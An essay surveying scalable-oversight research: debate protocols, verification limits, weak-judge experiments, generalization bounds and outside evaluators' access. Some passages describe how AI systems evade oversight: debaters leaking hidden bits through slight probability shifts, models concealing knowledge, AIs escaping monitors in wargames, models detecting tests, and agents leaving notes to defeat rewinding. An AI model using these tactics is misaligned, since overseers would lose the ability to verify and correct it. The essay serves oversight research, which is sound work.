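Recursive debate is vulnerable to *obfuscated arguments*, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with prime numbers. Suppose a defender claims that 8,051 is prime, divides the numbers from 2 to 8,050 into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. The challenger should pick the range that contains 83 and 97, whose product is 8,051.

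If we replace 8,051 with the product of two 1,000-bit primes, both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test to show quickly that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. To win, the challenger must find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. The debaters therefore know that the argument contains a flaw but can't find it. A challenger that guesses among ten subclaims in each of six rounds may have only one chance in a million of reaching the flaw.

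*Prover–estimator debate* removes the need to find it. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judges the last one. The prover earns a reward proportional to any error whose direction it predicted correctly.

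If one of ten subclaims is false and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which, the estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so the prover gains very little from the obfuscated argument.

An honest prover faces a similar obstacle, because a dishonest estimator can express slight doubt about many true subclaims. The protocol therefore accepts only arguments that tolerate such doubt. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε and every way of making random errors in which each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

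P(the verdict on the main claim changes) ≤ ρε.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and 66 do. The verdict changes only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If a random 17 of them are wrong, each is wrong with probability 17/66, or about 26%, and the verdict always changes, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one error among them changes the verdict, and ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims to be true, like the one about factors, has ρ = q.

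For a debate of depth d with q subclaims per round, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on the prover's average reward:

- If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its decomposition is ρ-stable on nearly all inputs, it can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all inputs, whatever the estimator does.
- For any strategy of the prover's, some estimator keeps its reward to at most P(the prover's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. This estimator is a circuit with on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² gates, each of which may consult the prover's strategy.

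A prover therefore cannot use an unstable argument to earn the reward for a false claim, but it may also fail to earn the reward for a true claim if it has only unstable arguments for it. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for q = 10 subclaims, so q must stay small. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no efficient way to find one, because its construction needs the true answers. The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability, and the bounds above come from the corrected version of July 2026.

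### Sampling the subclaims that matter

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The defender states an answer to every subclaim. The challenger weights the subclaims so that every set of errors that could flip the verdict has total weight at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the *fractional block sensitivity* of the argument, which equals the stability constant ρ. With 66 supporting papers, each gets weight 1/17 and the sum is again 66/17.

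If ρ exceeds an agreed limit, the defender loses. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random in proportion to the weights, and the debate continues on that subclaim. When the main claim is false, correcting all the defender's wrong answers would change the verdict, so the challenger picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d rounds, the challenger catches the defender with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

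With ρ = 4 and three rounds, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, so 191 debates catch it with at least 95% probability. If every claim rests on 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take 970,299 judgements. The challenger doesn't have to know which subclaims are false. The guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does.

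Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better with an unrestricted judge. If every step has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final questions differ, the challenger and the judge together need at least

(1 − 2δ)ρ^d

judgements to keep the chance of error below δ. Doubly-efficient debate does not escape this bound, although its judge asks only one question, because its challenger has to work through the whole tree.

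As in the adversary argument, the proof alters the answers to questions that the checkers are unlikely to ask. The altered answers must still be ones that a possible judge could give, so the argument may fail if the overseer knows enough about how the judge answers.

### A single prover and a restricted judge

Chen and colleagues found two kinds of computation for which one untrusted prover is enough. One kind is *robust*, meaning that the output stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the answers from the oracle, here a human judge, change. For example, suppose a claim holds if most of 1,000 judgements favour it, and 600 do. A prover that denies the claim has to falsify at least 100 answers. It commits to a list of all the questions and answers, and uses an ordinary interactive proof to show that the list leads to its stated output. The verifier then asks the judge 29 randomly chosen questions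 from the list again, and catches a false answer with probability 95%. If only 505 judgements favoured the claim, the verifier would need to ask 598 questions.

The other kind allows any computation but restricts the judge, whose answers must be given by a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial, G, that encodes the questions and another, F, that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point u and uses a single oracle query to check that F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u). If even one listed answer is false, the two sides of this equation are different low-degree polynomials, which agree at very few points.

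The number of answers the verifier must check therefore depends on how expressive the judgement oracle is. For a computation that depends on every one of 1,024 answers, the verifier must check them all if the judge is unrestricted, but needs only one query if the judge is low-degree. The restriction saves queries by ruling out judges who differ on only one question. Chen and colleagues see the result as a step towards judges whose behaviour a simple kind of model can learn. They suggest databases as an application, since any table has a low-degree extension, although someone trustworthy must compute it. Human judgement fits less well, because a person cannot answer a question that corresponds to a random point between two clauses.

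The table gives the number of judgements that the verifier requests, leaving out logarithms and the factor for the desired confidence. The number of stages is the length of the longest chain of questions in which each question depends on earlier answers.

| Assumption | Judgements | Dishonest provers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Robust computation with d stages of questions | d/ε | Any |
| Robust computation and cryptography | 1/ε | Limited to polynomial time |
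| Low-degree judge and cryptography | 1 | Limited to polynomial time |
| Robust computation and rewinding | 1/ε | Any that the verifier can fully rewind |

The last row comes from *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026). A verifier that controls the machine running an AI model can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask a different question. The model's answer to one question then cannot depend on the others, so it has to answer as if reading from a fixed document. Rewinding replaces cryptographic commitments, which helps if cryptography becomes less reliable. Guan and colleagues cite AI-discovered results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time, and a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that follows from those results.

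The experiments used circuits with up to 67 million oracle calls, and the judge was a small program that recognizes handwritten digits. The verifier needed about 76 queries at every circuit size. Above about seven million calls, it was also faster than running the circuit, not counting the one-time work of reading the circuit's description. The guarantee fails if the model has any storage outside the saved state. For instance, an AI agent with internet access could leave itself notes about earlier questions.

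A judge can also sign each answer cryptographically so that the prover can't invent answers. Chiesa and colleagues show that one prover is then enough for every computation with an oracle, robust or not. This reduces the verifier's work but not the judge's, because the judge must still answer and sign every oracle query in the computation.

### Correct verdicts that still steer the judge

A debater can influence what the judge believes without causing a wrong verdict. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could show that it is unsafe, but choose evidence that also suggests maintenance was neglected, which the debater was not asked to settle.

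They measure this effect in doubly-efficient debate with a random oracle. The defender holds a hidden bit and shifts every probability it reports by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the bit. If Δ is below 1/(16d), an honest challenger almost never has grounds to object. The defender's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation outputs 1.

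The shifts add up, however. Over T steps, the transcript removes at least a fraction on the order of min(1, Δ²T) of the uncertainty about the hidden bit, provided that the steps are not nearly deterministic. For K = 1, Δ can be at most 1/2,400, so removing most of the uncertainty takes on the order of six million steps. The channel is therefore slow in the published protocol, but looser accuracy requirements would allow larger shifts and faster disclosure.

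As a partial remedy, the challenger can also object to the average error over the last W steps. This exposes a steady shift of at least 1/(d√W), so W must exceed 256 for the check to catch shifts that the 1/(16d) limit allows. Under this rule, a defender with such a shift wins at most one debate in 150, while an honest defender with a true claim still wins at least 60% of debates. A longer window takes the judge more work to check, and a debater could still hide information in other ways.

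### Learning what the judge will accept

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argues that worst-case complexity is the wrong measure of what debate can supervise, because no physical machine is likely to solve the hardest NP problems efficiently, let alone the hardest PSPACE problems. An AI system's advantage over people probably comes from facts it has learned. Training by debate also has to teach the debaters what the judge accepts, which earlier theory mostly assumed they already knew.

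In this model, a judge reads an input x and 2n arguments, which the defender and the challenger supply in turn, and outputs a label of 0 or 1. The judge *validates* a function h if, for every x, h(x) is the only label the defender can secure however the challenger replies. The debaters know that the judge belongs to a class V, but not which member of V it is. In each round, they receive an input, the defender predicts its label, and they debate. They then see the judge's verdict but never the true label. A mistake is a prediction that differs from h(x).

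The *debate learning dimension* of V is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on deterministic debaters that work together. Formally, a *debate tree* specifies the adversary's next verdict and input for every prediction and set of arguments the debaters could choose. Each path through the tree must fit at least one judge in V. A path's score is the number of mistakes under the least favourable function that still fits it. The depth of the tree is its lowest path score, and the dimension is the greatest depth of any tree.

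The main theorem states that a deterministic learner can learn a class of functions H with finitely many mistakes if and only if it has access to a class V of judges that validates exactly the functions in H and has finite dimension. The best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes equals that dimension.

The dimension is easy to calculate for judges who ignore the arguments and announce the correct label. If the label comes from one of the 1,025 cut-off filters on ten-bit strings, the dimension is 10, because a learner can rule out at least half of the remaining candidates with each mistake. For the single-point filters and the all-zero filter, it is 1, because the learner can predict 0 until it finds the flagged string. For the class of all possible filters, it is 1,024. A richer class of judges can therefore make supervision harder even when every verdict is correct. However, the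 single-point filters are among the easiest to learn, even though they are very hard to certify.

Competition between debaters can also hinder learning. In one example, there is a single question with an unknown answer, and the defender chooses between two arguments. One leads the judge to announce the right answer, and the other leads the judge to repeat whatever the challenger says. If the challenger always agrees with the defender, there is a one-in-four chance that the defender starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument and is never corrected. Judging the challenger by its worst-case number of losses does not rule out this behaviour, because an unbeatable defender could make any challenger lose every round. Lechner and colleagues instead count only the losses the challenger could have avoided. Under this measure, a challenger that always disagrees does best, and the expected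 number of mistakes is at most 1.5.

In another of their examples, opposed debaters can meet this improved standard and still be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The standard allows those mistakes but does not force them. The defender knows every label except one, and a single verdict reveals it, so an equally good competitor could also stop after one mistake. The example therefore shows a weakness in the worst-case standard more than a drawback of competition itself.

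For every d, there is a class of judges with dimension d for which k misjudged rounds can force on the order of kd mistakes. If the debaters cooperate, a randomized strategy guarantees at most 16kd mistakes on average. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels, the number of mistakes exceeds k by only about √(kd) + d, up to constants. With d = 10 and k = 100, and ignoring constants, that is about 142 mistakes in ordinary learning, compared with as many as 1,000 in debate.

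The theory counts mistakes but not computing time, and the judge must still give a verdict in every round. It therefore adds to the complexity results the requirement that a debate be possible to learn as well as easy enough to judge.

### Ability, decomposition and error

Debate needs at least one debater that argues effectively for the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because it depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Two copies of the same model have equal ability, but also the same blind spots. If neither copy recognizes a bad clause, the challenger never points it out, so the lawyer never reads it. Doubly-efficient debate tolerates a dishonest debater with far more computing power, but only if the honest one can carry out the whole computation.

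The protocols also assume a rule for combining small judgements into an answer. If the rule is that most published papers must support a claim, a debate can establish whether they do, but not whether their support makes the claim true. Some subjects may also lack stable decompositions. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical subclaims and reserving prover–estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

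*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that most of this theory treats the judge's answers as correct by definition. Asking repeatedly can average out random variation in those answers, but it cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. Zhang and colleagues instead model a person who sometimes makes mistakes when checking a question with a definite answer, such as whether a conference schedule has conflicts.

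In this protocol, the reviewer accepts a claim after enough successful checks and rejects it at the first failure. Suppose each check has a one-in-ten chance of exposing a false claim. Without human error, 29 checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim to below 5%. But if the reviewer wrongly fails 1% of checks on true claims, 29 checks also reject about a quarter of true claims. Adding checks would reject even more of them, so the reviewer needs checks that are easier to carry out correctly or more likely to expose a false claim.

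## How far the theorems apply to trained models

The theorems concern worst cases over a whole class of functions, or protocols that at least one party follows exactly. A trained model is a single function. Arguments about overseeing trained models usually rest on three broader claims: that checking work is easier than producing it, that a weaker overseer cannot check a stronger system, and that large neural networks can represent so many functions that audits are hopeless. Whether each claim is right depends on what the overseer is trying to establish.

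### Checking work and producing it

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defended the first claim in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted AI systems to do most alignment research while people focused on evaluating it, which saves effort only if evaluating research is easier than doing it. Jason Wei makes a weaker claim in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, that some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to verify than to solve. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth attributes a stronger claim to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, that verifying solutions is generally easy.

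As formal support, Leike cites the belief of most computer scientists that P differs from NP. If they are right, some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are quick to check. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture does not show how much useful work belongs there. Some tasks are easier to do than to check. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops. An overseer can avoid this problem by rejecting any program that does not obviously stop, which restricts the programs to a smaller class. That works when the task has an obviously correct solution and the overseer can reliably judge what is obvious.

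Leike's most relevant everyday example is peer review. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree by missing the same flaw.

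How hard it is to verify a claim about computer code depends on the claim. A report that a program fails on a particular input is easy to confirm by running it, whatever class the program comes from. A claim that the program has no bugs is harder to verify because it covers every input. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike proposes helping people check harder work with assistants arranged in levels. People can evaluate level-one tasks alone. They evaluate level-two tasks, such as writing a large program, with an assistant that points out possible bugs and whose own work they can check. That assistant's successor helps with level three, and so on. The scheme is much like a debate with a fixed number of turns.

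A person can confirm each bug an assistant reports, but a report of no bugs is only as reliable as the assistant. In an OpenAI experiment that Leike describes, people found 50% more flaws in summaries with model-written critiques than without them. That result doesn't show how many flaws they still missed. Leike also sees no reliable way yet to know when an assistant on a higher level deserves trust.

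Leike accepts several exceptions to the principle. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a scribble is genuine. If a program might be malicious and the overseer doesn't dare to run it, rewriting it could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another Leike proposal, objected more generally that choosing the research that looks best to a reviewer also favours research that fools the reviewer.

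Checking an answer may also take the same knowledge as giving one, as with a question about a historical date. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites two studies. One found that a single model, Qwen-2, generated and verified answers equally well on a set of factual questions. In the other, models generated answers better than they verified them. The paper attributes the Qwen-2 result to the facts being widely covered, and still finds a gap between generating and verifying for facts in general.

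### Weaker overseers in experiments

As a statement about all work, the second claim is false. The Lean and Mathlib communities used small checking programs to certify Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a verifier in an interactive proof can check computations far beyond its own power. Both require an exact statement of what is to be proved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, is the best-known defender of a version of the claim, arguing that people could not verify the proposals that would matter most from a superhuman system, such as a solution to alignment.

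The evidence is less encouraging where the overseer has to use judgement. Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that research on hard tasks without clear-cut answers had made little progress during 2025. Leike's best guess was that the available tasks of this kind do not benefit from reasoning. The essay also says that overseeing models whose actions people no longer understand is an unsolved problem.

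Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes early experiments in which people answered exam questions and questions about long texts under time pressure. When they could consult an unreliable chatbot, they did substantially better than either the chatbot or people working alone.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) tested debates in which people argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. Human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% when they heard a single adviser who argued for a wrong answer half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for model judges.

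In both studies the debaters' advantage was that they had read the story. The results therefore show that debate can make up for a judge's missing information, but they don't show whether it can make up for a lack of ability. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat asking the judge directly when only the debaters could see the text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information. All three studies test claims about single answers and report average accuracy on a set of questions. Such averages can't establish that a debate protocol is sound, because soundness has to hold against the most misleading debater possible.

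Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games between a *guard*, which tries to keep control, and an opponent that tries to evade it. Every model received one Elo rating as a guard and another as an opponent. As in chess,

P(guard wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400)).

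They then fitted each game rating to the model's general ability, using a straight line that can level off at either end. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A 400-point lead corresponds to winning about 91% of votes. The table gives the predicted success rates when the opponent leads the guard by 400 points in general ability.

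| Game | What the guard must do | Kind of claim tested | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify one hidden killer by discussion and voting | A fact about one player | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right one of two answers | A single answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer reads a program and decides whether it hides a wrong output | A universal claim, with white-box access | 10.0% |
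| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping within five turns | None about a function, only the outcome of a contest | 9.4% |

These predictions allow the guard to work in stages. It first oversees a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the guard for an even stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so if two stages each have an 80% chance of success, the whole process has a 64% chance. Engels and colleagues chose the number of stages that gave the highest overall chance of success.

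The debate figure looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The figure for Backdoor Code may understate how often backdoors would be detected. Stronger attackers were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no harder to spot. Part of the predicted decline therefore comes from the attackers' growing skill as programmers. All the rates come from lines fitted to results from models that were available by early 2025 and had been prompted to misbehave.

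### Peer models and concealed knowledge

A second model can also check the first without a conversation. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, let one model answer a question and measure how surprised another model is by the answer. Their measure is

exp(−average log-probability that the second model gives to each token of the answer),

where tokens are words or word fragments. If the second model gives each token a probability of 1%, the score is 100. In one example, the first model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives that year a low probability.

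They judged the score by the chance that a random wrong answer ranks above a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, this chance averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B, a model of the same size, it was 0.90. On MMLU, the result did not depend noticeably on how much better the second model was. But the second model was always about as large as the first or larger, so these experiments do not test weaker overseers. The method also does not detect mistakes that both models have learned. Like the debate studies, it tests claims about single answers and reports an average.

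Detecting what a model hides is harder. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) made models feign ignorance of a topic, such as athletes or wars, through further training or an instruction in the prompt. They trained a small classifier to recognize these models from short stories the models wrote. They used stories because a real auditor would not know which topic to ask about.

With models of about 7 to 12 billion parameters, the classifier recognized when a model had been trained to conceal more than 95% of the time, even for models and topics it had not seen. This training made the text noticeably less fluent and more repetitive. Prompting a model to conceal left fainter traces. The classifier then reached at most 73%, even after training on text from the audited model, and it usually failed on unfamiliar models and topics. Ten computer science students, who first saw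 labelled examples, scored 64% for concealment by prompt and 70% for concealment by training, compared with 50% for guessing.

The classifier did no better than chance at detecting when Llama3-70B, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5 had been prompted to conceal something, even though it was again trained on text from the same model. Larger classifiers did not help. In the Qwen3 family, detection also became harder as models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. This may be because a more capable model can follow an instruction to hide one topic without changing how it writes about anything else.

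The claim that a model conceals nothing covers every input, and the classifier looks for evidence against it in inputs unrelated to the hidden topic. As the model gets better at limiting the change to that topic, it comes closer to the altered copy in the adversary argument. Ashok and colleagues recommend giving auditors the weights so they can run the model without a hidden prompt. That would defeat concealment that relies on the prompt, but not concealment built into the weights.

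### What a network can represent and what training produces

The closest published versions of the third claim are Godinot and colleagues' result on model owners who can fit any audit answers and Agarwal's statistical barrier. Expressiveness doesn't prevent an overseer from verifying an average claim about a fixed model. Whether it prevents them from verifying a universal claim depends on whether they have to allow for every function the architecture can represent.

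Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A network with 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images in both cases. On new images, it scored 86% after training on the true labels and 10%, no better than chance, after training on the random ones. Another network fitted 95% of about a million random labels in 1,000 categories.

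"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs with d features each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which have 3,072 features each, about 103,000 parameters are enough.

Both runs used the same architecture and training method, so the difference in labels explains why the first network worked on new images and the second did not. An overseer who knows that a network comes from ordinary training on real data can therefore reasonably expect it to behave differently from most functions the architecture can represent. But the random-label runs show that the same training method will produce a useless function if the data lead to one.

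Many researchers explain the success of training by a preference for simple functions. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) object that the theorems of learning theory connect the simplicity of a *class* of functions to small differences between training error and true error. The newer explanations appeal to properties of a single trained model, such as small weights, and Sterkenburg and colleagues find no theorem that connects those properties to good predictions. An overseer who expects training to select from a smaller class must therefore rely mostly on empirical evidence so far.

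### Generalization bounds for language models

A partial exception is a bound based on compression. Suppose someone fixes an encoding before seeing the training data. At most 2^k models have a description of exactly k bits, so a model with a short description belongs to a small class, even if the architecture can represent vastly more. For a loss between 0 and 1 and m independent training examples, the true loss then exceeds the training loss by at most about

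√((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers call a bound *vacuous* if it is no better than what random guessing achieves.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, used a sharper version for the Pythia language models. They measured the loss in nats per token, where lower is better and random guessing from 50,000 tokens scores about 11. In their typical case, a model has one parameter for every 20 training tokens and stores each parameter in three bits. The bound on the gap adds up four terms:

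1.22 + 0.03 + 0.47 + 0.10 ≈ 1.8 nats.

The first term reflects the size of the description, the second the variation in the loss, and the last two the increases caused by limiting the worst losses and by compression. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 3.8 nats. That corresponds to choosing among about 45 equally likely tokens, compared with seven on the training data and 50,000 for guessing. The bounds improved with the size of the model, so more parameters do not always weaken the guarantee.

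Other bounds are closer to the loss from guessing. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the internal features a model uses rather than on its parameters. For GPT-2 Small, the bound with 200,000 calibration samples is 14.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for guessing and a measured loss of 7.4. With 32,000 samples, the bound is vacuous. For the larger Gemma-2B, it is 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 for guessing.

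The tightest current results cover further training of an existing model. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They trained a capable teacher, then taught a student to imitate it while adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers. Only the student's change from the original model counts towards k. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

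The formula shows how much compression this takes. With 456,285 mathematics problems and 64 answers to each, a change of 5,500 bits, or less than 700 bytes, lowers the guarantee by about 7.3 points. Above roughly a million bits, the guarantee disappears. The student also kept only 84% to 97% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that most such bounds hold for the compressed model and not necessarily for the original one.

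An overseer with new test data does not need the compression bounds. Zhu and colleagues note that the term for the description's length drops out if the model was fixed independently of the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, 4,096 new problems are then enough to guarantee, at 95% confidence, that a model of any size has an accuracy no more than 1.9 points below the measured one. The compression bounds are useful mainly for explaining why training works, or when all the available data was used for training.

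These guarantees also concern average behavior on the training distribution, and a function with a short description can still misbehave on rare inputs. A function that misbehaves on one 300-bit input can be described by adding those 300 bits and a short instruction to the description of the well-behaved function. In the mathematics example, 300 more bits would weaken the guarantee by only 0.2 points. The class of compressible functions can therefore contain the same altered copies that make universal claims hard to certify.

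### When an overseer can rely on the smaller class

An overseer who relies on a smaller class for a universal claim needs a reason, independent of the tests, to exclude the altered copies. The architecture can provide one, for example when a model is linear by construction. Knowing how the model was trained provides a weaker but still useful reason. If the developer used ordinary data and nobody tried to plant a behaviour, unwanted behaviour will probably show up on many related inputs, as it did for most of the planted behaviours that Haselhorst and colleagues studied.

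Choosing among models by their test results weakens this reasoning. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 tests. If a developer trains five such models, each with different failures, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. If the developer uses one test set to choose among 1,000 models, estimating all their error rates to within 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 53,000 samples, compared with 18,400 for a single model.

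Training directly on the test answers is worse, because it can select any function that training can reach. The networks of Zhang and colleagues fitted 50,000 arbitrary labels, so they could also have memorized the correct answers to an audit of 18,400 questions. This can happen without cheating. If developers keep correcting the misbehaviour their tests reveal, the tests gradually become part of the training, and the remaining failures are increasingly ones the tests miss.

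A model that can detect when it is being tested causes a similar problem without any selection by its developer. It can behave well on every test and differently in use, so passing any number of tests does not bound its failure rate in use. Leike's essay of January 2026 gives some evidence of how much this matters. Anthropic's main measure of alignment at that time was automated auditing, in which one model is used to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. This measures average behavior over the scenarios that the auditing model generates.

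Anthropic found some training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to detect when it was being tested, and removed it. The final model detected tests less often and behaved better. Leike concludes that detecting tests had some effect on behaviour, but a small one compared with the improvement during 2025. His estimate of the effect relied on access to the model's internals and predates every model released in 2026.

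### The access of outside evaluators in late 2026

Many outside evaluators still have only query access, which is enough to check claims about the average behavior of the version they test. An evaluator who also wants to assume the model belongs to a smaller function class needs to know how the developer trained and selected it. Two recent arrangements may help evaluators get this information.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

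In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Goodfire specializes in interpreting the internals of neural networks, which requires at least gray-box access.

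Neither arrangement matches just one form of access in the theorems. An evaluator who runs a model through its ordinary interface has query access, even if they work closely with the developer. Gray-box or white-box access also lets the evaluator read activations or weights, and run the model without a hidden prompt. Outside-the-box access includes training records, source code and conversations with staff, which can show how many candidates the developer tried and whether the tests influenced the training.

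Evaluators who stay with a developer can also repeat their tests after each update, and may be able to check that the model they tested is the one customers use. An outside auditor would need a commitment to the weights and a proof for each answer to show this. But a resident evaluator depends on the developer for records, and no soundness guarantee covers those records, because the developer could leave out a training run.
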